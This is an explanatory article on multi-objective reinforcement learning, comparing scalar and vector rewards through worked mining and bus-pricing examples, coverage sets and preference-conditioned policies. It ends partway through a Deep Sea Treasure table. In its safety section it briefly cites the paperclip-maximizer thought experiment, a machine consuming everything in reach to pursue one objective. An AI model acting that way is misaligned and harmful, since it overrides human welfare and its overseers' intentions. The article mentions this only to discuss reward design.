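# Deferred scalarization in reinforcement learning: a real difference from scalar reward, or the same thing renamed?

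## The dispute over scalar and vector rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. Each time the agent takes an action, its surroundings change and it receives a reward, a number that scores that step. Over many steps it learns a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. A good policy earns a high return, which is the total reward over a whole run. In long tasks, later rewards usually count somewhat less than early ones. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) lists robot control, game playing, patient care and the running of lifts and power systems among the tasks that can be treated this way.

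In most reinforcement learning research, the reward is a single number, a scalar. But many tasks have several objectives. A self-driving car should arrive quickly and burn little fuel, and past some point it can only do better at one by doing worse at the other. The designer can combine the two objectives into one number before the car starts learning, or give the car a vector reward, which has a separate number for each objective. Multi-objective reinforcement learning is the study of agents with vector rewards.

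Defenders of scalar reward and their critics disagree about whether using a vector has any advantage. An agent has to choose one action at a time, and to do so it seems to need a single ranking of its options. The defenders therefore argue that the vector must be reduced to one number eventually, and may as well be reduced at the start. The critics reply that the timing of the reduction matters a good deal.

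### A mine with two minerals

Roijers and colleagues explain the basic ideas with a mining task, illustrated here with invented numbers. A machine digs for two days, staying at one of four sites throughout, so there are four policies. Its owner cares about copper and zinc, so each day's reward is a pair of numbers, the tonnes of copper and the tonnes of zinc.

| Policy | Day 1 | Day 2 | Return | Score, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Score, weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
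|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North pit | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | (10, 0) | 5 | 8 |
| South pit | (0, 5) | (0, 5) | (0, 10) | 5 | 2 |
| Ridge | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (6, 6) | 6 | 6 |
| Old quarry | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 |

The owner can rule out the old quarry because the ridge yields more of both minerals. Each of the other three policies is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy beats it on one objective without doing worse on another. Their value vectors, (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6), make up the Pareto front. To choose among them, the owner also has to consider how much she cares about each mineral, which the tonnages do not include.

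Scalarization turns the pair into one number, usually through a weighted sum in which the weights give the importance of each objective. For a mine, the weights could be the market prices. The ridge scores highest with equal weights, but the north pit scores highest with weights of 0.8 on copper and 0.2 on zinc. Any rule that scores a vector is a utility function, whether or not it is a weighted sum.

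Now the owner can scalarize early. She pays the machine half a point per tonne of either mineral, day by day, and it learns from those points alone. Or she can defer the scalarization, let the machine learn the tonnages, and apply the weights when it is time to choose a policy. Under equal weights the ridge earns 3 points a day for two days on the early scheme, which makes 6. On the deferred scheme the pair (6, 6) becomes 6. The agreement is no accident, because a weighted sum distributes over addition:

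w · (r₁ + r₂ + …) = w · r₁ + w · r₂ + …

Here w stands for the weights and each r for one day's reward vector. Roijers and colleagues show that the same step is valid for discounted rewards and for averages over chance outcomes. The defenders of scalar reward are therefore right when the weights are known and the rule is a weighted sum. Roijers and colleagues conclude that in this case several objectives pose no special difficulty and ordinary single-objective methods are enough.

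Two changes to the example count against them. First, suppose the owner doesn't know next month's prices. The north pit is best if copper's weight is above 0.6, the south pit if it is below 0.4, and the ridge in between, so she would like to have all three policies ready. Together they form a coverage set, a collection that contains a best policy for every utility function the user might have (here, every weighted sum). Second, suppose instead that the ridge yields only (4, 4). It is still Pareto-optimal, but its weighted score is 4 whatever the weights, while one of the two pits always scores at least 5, so no weighted sum will select it. An owner who has promised some of each mineral to different clients may still want the ridge.

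### The case for one number

The view that a single number is enough is called the reward hypothesis. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* traces it to the computer scientist Richard Sutton in 2004. According to Sutton, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of one scalar signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts this influential idea among the field's three dogmas. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) aims to specify exactly which conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

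Sutton's hypothesis allows that a task can have several objectives. As Roijers and colleagues read it, it implies that any such task can be converted into another task with a single reward that adds up over time.

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made a larger claim in their 2021 paper "Reward is enough", proposing that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. Their example is an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect very many, it might have to learn to classify pebbles, understand tides, use tools, persuade people to help, and even build a company. A simple reward could therefore lead to complex abilities in a rich environment.

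On multiple objectives they were brief. They wrote that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives", and that it can likewise represent trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They did acknowledge that other researchers formulate multi-objective problems separately. But they regarded these as special cases, and argued that a solution to a specialized problem does not usually generalize, whereas a solution to the general problem covers the special cases too. The general problem, for them, is maximizing one cumulative reward. Sutton seems to have held a blunter version for some time. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, recall that after a talk they gave in 2015 he told them "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". (That is his opponents' recollection, though nothing in the 2021 paper conflicts with it.)

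### The case against

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied within the year in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). They accept that maximizing reward may explain a lot about intelligence, but dispute the assumption that the reward can be a scalar. The journal version appeared in 2022.

They begin with the limits of weighted sums, which the poorer ridge illustrates. The argument is correct but narrower than the paper's title, because a weighted sum is only one way to make a scalar. The owner could reward the machine each day for whichever mineral it found less of, and then the poorer ridge would earn 2 points a day and the two pits nothing. She could even give one point for every day spent at the ridge, but to write that reward she must already have compared the sites and chosen one, so the learning hasn't helped her compare them. The argument shows that weighted sums miss some policies,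 and it takes a further argument to show that every scalar reward does.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues offer lexicographic preferences as an exception. An agent with these preferences might compare two policies on safety and consider cost only if they tie exactly. No single number can represent such an ordering when the values vary continuously. With a finite list of policies, however, a large enough weight on safety produces the same ranking, so the exception seems to matter less in practice than in theory.

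Their argument from flexibility seems stronger. An agent with a vector reward can follow the policy that is best for today's preferences while learning about policies that would be best for other preferences. Researchers call this multi-policy learning, and Vamplew, Smith and colleagues hold that an agent that only observes a scalar cannot readily do it. In the mine example, the north and south pits both score 5 under equal weights. A machine that has recorded only those scores cannot predict that one pit will score 8 and the other 2 when copper's weight rises to 0.8.

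They also argue that the vector formulation is the more general one, because a scalar reward is just a vector reward with n = 1, where n is the number of objectives. Methods built for any n therefore also handle scalar rewards, but methods built for scalar rewards do not handle every n. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the two sides use "general" differently. Silver and his co-authors call a formulation general if it can express every goal, while their critics call it general if it accepts every kind of reward signal. If Sutton's hypothesis were true, every problem with n = 2 could be translated faithfully into one with n = 1, and the number of objectives would not settle the dispute, so the n = 1 argument depends on the other arguments.

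Much of the paper is about animals. Pain calls for an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days, and Vamplew, Smith and colleagues conclude from this difference in time scale that one signal could not carry both. They grant that a region of the human brain may represent something like a common currency of value, but how much something is worth in that currency depends on context, since food is worth more to a hungry animal. This is suggestive, but a defender of scalar reward could reply that hunger is part of the animal's situation, and a scalar reward can depend on the situation.

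Evolution can be used to support either side. It selects for reproduction alone, which is arguably a single objective, but it has produced creatures with many separate drives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues concede that an agent with a scalar reward could, in principle, develop its own internal vector in the same way. Their reply is about engineering. They argue that the agent would have to restructure itself and would still need a way to make decisions using that vector, and that it is more practical for designers to build in both the vector and the decision method from the start.

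The last point in dispute is safety. The pebble collector reminded the critics of the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine built to make paperclips consumes everything in reach to make more. A reward that omits human welfare is dangerous because of the omission rather than because it is scalar, since a designer could add a penalty for harm to a scalar reward too. The critics' more specific claim is that people will find it easier to write down several objectives than to design one number that balances them all correctly.

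### Is it only a new name?

The most direct challenge to all this came from Steven Byrnes, a researcher who likes vector rewards. He was commenting on *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, in which Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert made the case for the approach on an AI safety research forum in 2021. Byrnes asked whether someone who calculates a vector of values V and then applies a scalarization function S to it is just "doing normal single-objective RL, using the objective function S(V)".

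The question has force because it applies to any S, whether a weighted sum, a threshold or something more unusual. As long as S returns a number and the agent picks the option with the highest number, an observer can describe the agent as pursuing one complicated objective. The word "multi-objective" then seems to describe only how somebody wrote the program.

Byrnes exempted two things from his own challenge: a human's ability to inspect V, and a human's ability to change S while the system is running. He thought a single objective function couldn't provide these, even a complicated one built out of many parts. He suspected that brains also change S as they run. For example, a plan that involves eating gains points when you are hungry and loses them when you are nauseous.

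Ben Smith, the first author of the post, replied that the name was a semantic matter, but he would not call his own system single-objective. It learns a separate value for each objective and combines the values when it selects an action. He said he could have accepted Byrnes's description if he had combined the objectives in the reward.

Where in the program the scalarization happens matters because an objective and a reward are different things. Byrnes's S(V) is a standard for judging a policy as a whole, while a reward is a number that arrives at each step and is summed over the run. Roijers and colleagues accordingly split the conversion from many objectives to one into two steps: specifying a scalarization function, then constructing a task with additive scalar rewards in which the expected return of every policy equals its scalarized value. Byrnes's relabeling accomplishes the first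 step but does not address the second. For weighted sums, the second step follows immediately from the equation above. For other utility functions, it may be difficult or may require the agent to keep a record of everything it has received so far.

Another commenter in the thread reported that an agent is more risk-averse and learns more slowly when it applies a nonlinear function to each reward rather than to the learned values. The commenter attributed the risk aversion to the function magnifying a bad moment before it can average out against good ones. The comment gives no figures, so it suggests where a difference might lie but not how large it is.

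### What the critics concede

For the most part, advocates of vector rewards accept that the vector must at some point be collapsed to a scalar. Roijers and colleagues base their whole classification of methods on the premise that selecting a policy to execute means collapsing its value vector to a scalar. This scalarization may be implicit, happening only in the mind of a user who picks one of three options, but, they write, "it nonetheless occurs". Peter Vamplew and Diederik Roijers co-wrote both this survey and the later reply to Silver and his co-authors, so the premise was not a concession to their opponents.

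Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley say much the same in their January 2022 forum post. They write that an agent with a vector reward also scalarizes, but does so internally after receiving the reward, whereas with a scalar reward this step happens outside the agent beforehand. Lexicographic comparison is the exception, since the agent compares vectors directly without reducing them to a single number.

Both camps accept that choosing among policies requires some ranking, and nearly always a numerical one. They disagree about what an agent, or its owner, can still do if the rewards are combined into a single number only later. Three questions, applicable to any particular system, help to tell a real difference from a change of vocabulary.

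If a scalar reward fixed in advance can produce the same behaviour as a vector reward, then the vector is a convenience for that task and that set of preferences. A scalar reward can do this when the utility function is a weighted sum with known weights. For other utility functions, it depends. Suppose an owner wants at least 4 tonnes of zinc and, subject to that, as much copper as possible. After the first day, nobody can say whether the machine will reach the threshold. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley point out that in such a case the designer must keep the running totals outside the agent and give no reward until the run is over, which makes learning slow. If chance plays a part, the agent must also see the running totals to act well. They argue that the agent is then receiving the vector anyway and might as well learn from it. A defender of scalar reward can accept all of this and still maintain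 that the conversion exists. Cases where no scalar reward gives the right behaviour, however much the designer tracks, would be harder for the defender.

**What must be relearned when preferences change?** Byrnes's second exemption concerns this question. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley claim that an agent with a scalar reward has to discard its policy and learn a new one when the reward changes, while an agent that has learned about all the objectives can switch at once. They admit that the difference is smaller for an agent that keeps a model of how its surroundings respond to its actions, because it can reuse the model and only has to learn the new reward. They also admit that learning from vectors generally takes more computation, which increases with each added objective. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile will depend on how often preferences change and how hard it is to relearn.

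Early and deferred scalarization can differ in who makes the trade-off and what they can see when they make it. Under early scalarization, an engineer must normally choose the weights before there are any results to look at. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues object that engineers are seldom ethicists or legal experts and may not be responsible for the system when it is used. Deferred scalarization lets other people decide later. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a paper on aligning AI with the values of many different people, describes stakeholders picking the policy at run time when nobody can write down their utility function.

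Roijers and colleagues cite a finding from decision analysis that weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder for people than choosing among actual alternatives. The owner of the mine may have no idea how many tonnes of zinc a tonne of copper is worth to her, but may know straight away which she prefers of (10, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 10). A defender of scalar reward could fairly object that one can list these options without a vector-reward agent, by training three ordinary agents on three sets of weights and measuring the tonnages each brings in. That would work for the mine as the table gives it, but not for the owner who wants the poorer ridge, because no set of weights would lead an agent to choose the ridge.

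## A transport plan when the price of pollution is fixed, and when it changes

Besides the mine, Roijers and colleagues describe a public transport system that should carry commuters quickly and pollute little. The operator can express both objectives in money, because economists can estimate the value of the productivity lost to commuting, and the operator has to buy credits to cover its pollution. But the credits trade on an open market, and their price changes all the time.

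Suppose the operator runs a morning and an evening shift and can offer express or basic service on each. Each pair of invented numbers in the table gives the minutes saved and the credits used. A plan's score is 1 point for each minute saved minus p points for each credit used.

| Plan | Morning | Evening | Total | Score at p = 0.5 | Score at p = 2 | Score at p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
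| Full express | (6, 2) | (4, 4) | (10, 6) | 7 | −2 | −8 |
| Morning express | (6, 2) | (1, 0) | (7, 2) | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Basic service | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The operator could also run basic service in the morning and an express in the evening, for a total of (5, 4). It can ignore that option whatever the price of pollution, because morning express saves more minutes and uses fewer credits.

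### A fixed price

Suppose the price of a credit stays at 0.5. Under early scalarization, the operator gives the learning agent points at the end of each shift. An express morning earns 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 5 points and an express evening earns 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2, so full express earns 7. Under deferred scalarization, the agent adds up the pairs to get (10, 6), then subtracts the cost of the credits, which also leaves 7. The other two plans score 6 and 2 under either method, so both agents choose full express.

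Chance doesn't disturb the agreement. Suppose an express evening saves 6 minutes for 3 credits when the roads are clear and 2 minutes for 5 credits when they are jammed, and that each happens half the time. The average pair is (4, 4), which is worth 2 points. Scoring the two kinds of evening separately gives 4.5 and −0.5, and those also average 2. This property, called linearity of expectation, extends the equation from the mine to chance and discounting:

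E[Σ γᵏ (w · rₖ)] = w · E[Σ γᵏ rₖ]

Here rₖ is the reward vector at step k, w holds the weights (1 for minutes and −p for credits), γ is the discount that makes later rewards count less, and E is the average over all random outcomes. The equation holds for every policy, so both schemes rank all policies in the same order.

The defenders of scalar reward are therefore right in this case, as they were about the mine with known prices. Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020) agree in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, because the designer can predict what the agent will have to optimize when the weights are fixed.

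Keeping the objectives apart may still make learning easier. Roijers and colleagues report that most research with known weights has the agent learn a separate value for each objective and combine the values only when it selects an action. The usual argument is that each value is easier to estimate alone. For instance, a program that predicts pollution might not need the number of waiting passengers. That could shorten training, but it doesn't change which plan is best.

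All this assumes that somebody knows the price. A market can supply one, but many objectives have no market, and engineers pick the weights by trial and error. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, call this a "semi-blind manual process". The engineers guess some weights, train an agent, watch what it does and guess again. Hayes and colleagues warn that outcomes need not change in proportion to the weights. In the bus example, tripling p from 0.8 to 2.4 changes nothing, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 cuts the credits from 6 to 2. They also compare two studies of a controller for a wet clutch, which should engage both fast and smoothly. The earlier study used one scalar reward and got acceptable results. The later one tried several utility functions, and some of the resulting policies were better than any in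 the earlier study. Every one of those policies could have been trained on a scalar reward, so the comparison shows the risk of settling on a single set of weights too soon.

### A moving price

Full express saves 3 more minutes than morning express but uses 4 more credits, so it is worth running only when a credit costs less than 0.75. Morning express saves 5 more minutes than basic service but uses 2 more credits, so it is best when the price is between 0.75 and 2.5. Above 2.5, basic service is best. The three plans form a coverage set for all prices from zero upwards.

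Roijers and colleagues call this the unknown weights scenario. The weights are unknown while the agent is learning but known by the time it has to act, because the day's price is public. If the system is complex, the operator may not be able to compute a new plan every day. It can compute the whole set of plans once in advance, when it has computing power to spare. Each morning it looks up the price, uses it to score the plans, and runs the best one.

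We can see how much this helps when the price jumps from 0.5 to 2 by comparing three agents that all ran full express at the old price but stored different things.

An agent with a scalar reward may have stored only the score of 7. As in the mine example, that score cannot be converted to new weights, because 7 points at the old price could have come from 10 minutes and 6 credits, from 8 minutes and 2 credits, or from 7 minutes and no credits. At the new price, those plans would score −2, 4 and 7. The agent has to collect new rewards before it can detect that its plan is now a bad one.

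An agent that stored the pair (10, 6) can calculate that full express now scores −2, so the operator finds out on the first day that the plan costs more than it is worth. But the pair describes only full express and doesn't show what to run instead.

The agent with the coverage set has stored (10, 6), (7, 2) and (2, 0). At the new price, it computes −2, 3 and 2 and switches to morning express the same day, without running any experimental buses. The last two agents both had a vector reward, so a vector reward alone isn't enough for a quick switch. The agent also needs to have learned about plans that it had no reason to use at the time.

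A defender of scalar reward could point out that a plan's components can be recovered from its scalar scores at two prices. Morning express scores 6 at a price of 0.5 and 3 at a price of 2. It loses 3 points when the price rises by 1.5, so it must use 2 credits and save 7 minutes. With more objectives, this takes one score per objective, under suitably different weights. The defender is right, and a vector is only several scalars side by side. But anyone who recovers the components this way has to score the plan at more than one price, and so has not settled on one price before learning.

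### Building the set

The simplest way to get a coverage set is to run ordinary scalar training many times at different prices and record each resulting plan's minutes and credits. Roijers and colleagues consider this inefficient. An operator who trains at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 will get full express three times. Roijers and colleagues cite earlier work by Natarajan and Tadepalli, who started each new run from the policy learned for the most similar weights. This greatly reduced the experience needed for similar weights, but building a good set still typically took many samples.

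It also helps to choose the training prices well. Start with the extremes: if credits are free the agent finds full express, and if only credits matter it finds basic service. Those two plans tie at a price of 4/3, where each scores 2, and a missing plan has the most room to beat them there. Training at 4/3 turns up morning express, which scores about 4.3. The new plan ties with full express at 0.75 and with basic service at 2.5. Training at those two prices finds nothing better, and the search can stop after five runs. (A plan's score is a straight line in p, so a plan that beat the set anywhere would have to beat it at a tie or at one of the extremes.)

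The optimistic linear support algorithm uses this kind of reasoning to pick its training weights. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) combines it with successor features, a technique for agents that face many tasks in turn. In the bus example, the successor features ψ^π(s, a) would be a vector of the minutes and credits the agent can expect from now until the end of the day if it takes action a in situation s and then follows a stored plan π. The vector's score at any price is w · ψ^π(s, a).

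With several stored plans, the agent can use a rule called generalized policy improvement. At each decision it considers every available action followed by every stored plan, and takes the action that gives the highest score:

action = argmaxₐ max_π w · ψ^π(s, a)

An earlier theorem guarantees that this does at least as well as the best stored plan, and sometimes it does better. If the agent has stored only full express and basic service and the price is 2, those plans score −2 and 2. In the morning it considers an express followed by the basic plan, which would give (7, 2) and a score of 3, more than any other option. In the evening an express would score −4 and basic service 1, so it runs basic service and ends up following the morning express plan, which it never stored.

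Even the agent that knew only full express could have found morning express this way, if it had kept a pair for each action on each shift instead of one pair for the whole day. But the example is easy for this method because the evening's options don't depend on what happened in the morning. In harder tasks, the rule can miss the best policy. Alegre and colleagues prove that the rule always finds the best policy if the stored policies form a coverage set for weighted sums, so the agent can act optimally under any new weights without collecting more experience. For an incomplete set, they prove a limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best policy.

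### One policy for every price

Three plans are easy to store, but Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) argue in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* that the number of separate policies can grow significantly with the size of the task. They instead train a preference-conditioned policy, a single neural network that receives the weights as an input along with the situation. Roijers and colleagues had already described a 2011 method that used the weights as an input in a similar way.

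*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) describes how such training usually works. At the start of each run, the program draws new weights at random and gives them to the policy. The agent then acts and collects vector rewards. In the paper's version, a second network, the critic, estimates the future return on each objective separately. The program uses these estimates to calculate how much better or worse than expected each action was on each objective. It multiplies the results by the weights, adds them to get one number, and uses that number to adjust the policy. After training, the user can enter any weights and can change them partway through a run.

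Yang and colleagues improve on a simpler form of this training with a method they call envelope Q-learning. Their network outputs a Q-value for each action, which here is a vector of expected future returns. In ordinary Q-learning, the program updates the value of an action by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best next action. The obvious multi-objective version does this for one set of weights at a time. Envelope Q-learning also searches across weights. To update its estimate for w, it uses

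r + γ Q(s′, a′, w′)

where s′ is the next situation, and a′ and w′ are the next action and the weights that make w · Q(s′, a′, w′) largest. Suppose the network already has the right pair for a basic evening when its input is a price of 3, but a poor estimate when its input is a price of 2. The envelope update for price 2 can borrow the good pair immediately, whereas the simpler method would have to learn it again. Yang and colleagues prove that repeated exact updates converge to values with the best achievable score for every w. They tested the method on four tasks, and on the video game Super Mario Bros. with random weights they report roughly twice the performance of the simpler method.

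After the learning phase, their agent can also estimate the hidden weights of a new task from a few runs that return only scalar rewards. Scalar rewards are enough at that point because the agent has already learned how to behave under every set of weights and only has to identify which set applies.

Prices near the thresholds are hard for a single network to handle. At a price of 0.75, two plans tie, and a tiny change in the price moves the right answer from 6 credits to 2. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, note that weighted sums can cause such abrupt switches, and that methods based on them tend to concentrate on extreme solutions. They use a smooth nonlinear utility function instead. For tasks with finitely many states and actions, and policies that may randomize, they prove that each set of weights then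 has a single best return vector, which changes gradually as the weights change.

### Is the policy scalar after all?

Preference-conditioned policies strengthen the complaint that "multi-objective" is only a name. A defender of scalar reward can include the price in the agent's state. The state is then "morning shift, credits at 2", and an express morning in that state earns 6 − 2 × 2 = 2, a single number. On a day with a different price, both the state and the reward are different. Formally, the state s becomes (s, w) and the reward becomes w · r(s, a). This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so any standard algorithm applies. A policy that is optimal in every such state is optimal at every price, so a scalar agent with one extra input gives the operator everything a coverage set offers.

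The construction works, so the critics of scalar reward must concede part of their case. Vamplew and colleagues held that an agent that observes only a scalar cannot readily learn about preferences other than the current ones. It can if someone varies the weights during training and includes them in what the agent observes. Two results from research on vector rewards also support the defender of scalar reward. Alegre and colleagues show that successor features, which come from research on many scalar tasks, and multi-objective learning with weighted sums are mathematically the same problem, with the features of one serving as the rewards of the other. Kubo and colleagues find that even with their nonlinear utility function, each policy update amounts to solving a problem with a scalar reward, plus a penalty for straying from the previous policy. They recompute the weights in that reward at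 each update from the current policy's returns.

But the designer's training program still needs the vector of separate rewards, even if the agent never receives it. To reward the agent at a price of 2 on Monday and 0.7 on Tuesday, the operator must measure minutes and credits separately and combine them at each day's price. If the operator records only the points at a price of 0.5, it has a 5 for the express morning and cannot calculate from it that the right reward at a price of 2 is 2.

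Keeping separate records also makes each experience more useful. The buses would have saved the same minutes and used the same credits at any credit price, so a record of (6, 2) can inform the plan for every price, while a record of "2 points at a price of 2" applies only to that price. Roijers and colleagues make a similar point about off-policy learning, in which an agent learns about one policy from data it gathered while following another. The same data can then improve policies for many different weights.

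The renaming argument therefore refutes the claim that the agent itself must receive a vector. It doesn't show that the designer could have combined the rewards before learning without losing anything. Silver and his co-authors were right that a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but a reward with fixed weights represents only one combination.

### What it costs to wait

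Preparing for every price should take more experience than preparing for one, and Wu and colleagues calculate how much more in the worst case. They study a problem called preference-free exploration. In the first phase, the agent explores without knowing the weights. In the second, it receives weights and must produce a good policy from the data it has already collected. During exploration, their algorithm sets all the weights to zero and gives the agent a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, which spreads its exploration over the whole task.

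Leaving out constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs about

min{d, S} · H³SA / ε²

runs, where d is the number of objectives, S the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in a run, and ε the shortfall from the best possible score that the user will tolerate. Halving ε quadruples the number of runs. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always manage with fewer than about min{d, S} · H²SA / ε². If the weights are known in advance, the problem has in effect a single objective, d equals 1, and the factor min{d, S} disappears.

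That factor comes from not knowing the weights, and for the bus operator it is small. With two objectives it is at most 2, well within the constants that such formulas leave out. Wu and colleagues claim that the problem is harder than the single-objective one only when d is greater than 2. With ten objectives and a thousand states the factor is 10. Without a list of objectives, an agent that had to prepare for any reward function would face a factor of 1,000 in the same formula. So most of the saving comes from naming the objectives in advance, and leaving their weights open adds comparatively little. The estimate is less certain for long runs, because the upper bound exceeds the lower one by a factor of H and nobody had closed the gap when the paper appeared.

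Keeping one plan can also lose points when the price of pollution changes. Suppose the price alternates between 0.5 and 3. The best single plan is morning express, which scores 6 at the lower price and 1 at the higher. An operator that switches between full express and basic service scores 7 and 2, so the fixed plan loses a point every day. Wu and colleagues prove that their online algorithm, which learns while the weights keep changing, does better than a fixed plan in the long run. Its total shortfall over K runs grows roughly with the square root of K, so the average shortfall per run shrinks towards zero.

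These results apply to tasks with a finite number of states, and they assume that the agent already knows how each action scores on each objective and only has to learn how its surroundings respond. They also count only the experience the agent needs, not the computing time. After preference-free exploration, the agent has data but still has to compute a plan once the price is known. With a coverage set, the operator does that computing in advance. Roijers and colleagues accept that finding the set takes more computation than finding one plan, but the operator has to do it only once.

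### A policy that accepts any weights but serves few

Bounds of this kind don't cover large neural networks, and a network that takes weights as an input may make poor use of them. De las Heras Molins and colleagues argue that the usual measures can fail to detect this. One of these, expected utility, is often calculated by taking the best outcome for each set of weights from all those the agent has produced, even if the agent produced it in response to different weights. For example, a faulty agent might run basic service when the price is 0.5 and full express when it is 3. Its outcomes include the best plan for each price, so its measured scores are 7 and 2, but the operator actually gets 2 and −8. De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose an additional check, a rank correlation that shows whether the return on each objective rises with its weight.

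A more serious failure occurs when the agent no longer has the right behaviours. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) traces one such failure to hindsight relabeling, a technique meant to reduce how much experience an agent needs. It was developed for tasks in which an agent must reach a goal. If a robot aims for one spot and ends up at another, the training program can relabel the second spot as the goal, so that the robot learns from the run as a success. Some researchers have extended the idea to weights. After a run, the program replaces the weights the agent was given with ones that reflect the trade-off it achieved.

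The substitution is much less convincing for weights. Bonin and colleagues give the example of a simulated hopping robot that should balance speed against energy use but falls over after a few dozen steps. The trade-off it achieved reflects only its brief movement before the fall and has little to do with the requested balance. If this happens repeatedly, the critic learns mostly about a narrow range of weights.

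Bonin and colleagues also found a plain error in the standard version of the technique, which sets negative numbers to zero before turning the achieved rewards into weights. Costs usually count as negative rewards, so the full express plan would enter as (10, −6), become (10, 0), and teach the agent that its user cares only about minutes. On one walking task, correcting the error eliminated the harm. They used the corrected version for their main results, so those results test the idea itself, without this error.

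The main experiment tested four preference-conditioned algorithms on nine simulated control tasks, each with two or three objectives, making 36 combinations. Each run lasted 150,000 steps, and each comparison used about 16 random seeds, in some cases 32. Hindsight relabeling made the results worse in 19 combinations, had no clear effect in 16 and improved them in one. The largest drop was about four standard deviations.

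To see what had gone wrong, Bonin and colleagues measured the "abandoned preference mass", the share of all possible weights for which the agent delivered less than 90% of the utility of an agent trained without relabeling. In the harmed combinations it averaged 69%, even though the policy still accepted any weights a user might enter. The measure comes from the same outcomes as the performance scores, so, as they acknowledge, it redescribes the damage and can't explain it by itself.

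Changes to the training provide better evidence for the explanation. In one combination, Bonin and colleagues varied the share of experience that they relabeled. Relabeling a quarter or half of it did no harm. Performance fell by about half a standard deviation when they relabeled three quarters, and by about three and a half when they relabeled everything. To keep its range, the agent had to train on some experience with the original weights. In a related test, making the achieved trade-offs less noisy recovered only 7% of the loss, so noise doesn't seem to be the main cause.

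A simple repair is to blend the original weights with the achieved trade-off, three parts to one, instead of replacing them. With this ratio used throughout, the abandoned share in the harmed combinations fell from 69% to 6%, and 16 of the 19 recovered. The one combination that had benefited still did, but one that had been unaffected got worse, so blending is a good default but doesn't guarantee a good result. Bonin and colleagues caution that they tested only simulated control tasks with at most three objectives. It is not yet known how common the collapse is elsewhere, for example in language models that take weights as an input.

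A collapsed policy is in some ways worse than one with early scalarization. An engineer who fixes the price at 0.5 has at least made a choice that other people can read and dispute. In a collapsed policy, training has narrowed the choice by accident, but the choice still looks open because the policy accepts weights as input. The operator can check for collapse by entering several prices and recording the minutes and credits that result. If the policy runs full express at 0.5, 2 and 3, it has only one plan.

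## Gridworld tasks where a weighted sum misses the wanted policy

The bus operator wanted the plan with the best weighted sum at every price of pollution, and only the price was uncertain. The mine owner's problem is different in the version with the poorer ridge. Her policies A, B and C return (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) tonnes of copper and zinc. B, the ridge, is Pareto-optimal, but no weights select it. With nonnegative weights that sum to 1, B always scores 4, and at least one of the pits, A or C, scores 5 or more.

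On a plot with copper on one axis and zinc on the other, B lies below the straight line joining A and C. A weighted sum works like a ruler held at a fixed angle and moved in from far outside, and the first point it touches has the highest score. Whatever its angle, the ruler reaches A or C before B. B would need more than 5 tonnes of each mineral to lie above the line. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues describe such policies as lying in concave regions of the Pareto front.

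The owner could also toss a coin before each two-day run to decide which pit the machine goes to. Her average return would then be (5, 5), which beats B on both minerals. If she can store ore and only cares about her average over many runs, she has no use for B and loses nothing by using the weighted sum. But if she has promised some of each mineral to two clients after every run, tossing a coin means breaking her promise to one of them every time, because no single run yields (5, 5). B yields 4 tonnes of each mineral in every run.

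So B is worth having only if the user cares about the returns of each run rather than their average. A Pareto front built from average returns leaves B out when policies can be mixed at random. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* instead compares policies by the full distribution of their returns. The resulting set includes some policies that are optimal for certain users but missing from the Pareto front.

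### Deep Sea Treasure

Researchers often demonstrate the problem with Deep Sea Treasure, a gridworld that Vamplew and others introduced. The agent is a submarine that starts at the surface, in a corner of a small grid, and moves one square at a time. Ten treasures lie on the sea floor, and the more distant ones are worth more. The agent has two objectives, treasure and time. Each step subtracts 1 from its score on the time objective, and the run ends when the submarine reaches a treasure.

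The table gives the standard treasures and the fewest steps needed to reach each. The middle columns subtract 6 or 8 points per step from the treasure. The last column gives the return with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Treasure | Steps | Score at 6 per step | Score at 8 per step | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −5 | −7 | (1.00, −1.00) |
| 2 | 3 | −16 | −22 | (1.62, −2.71) |
| 3 | 5 | −27 | −37 | (1.97, −4.10) |
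| 5 | 7 | −37 | −51 | (2.66, −5.22) |
| 8 | 8 | −40 | −56 | (3.83, −5.70) |
| 16 | 9 | −38 | −56 | (6.89, −6.13) |
| 24 | 13 | −54 | −80 | (6.78, −7.46) |
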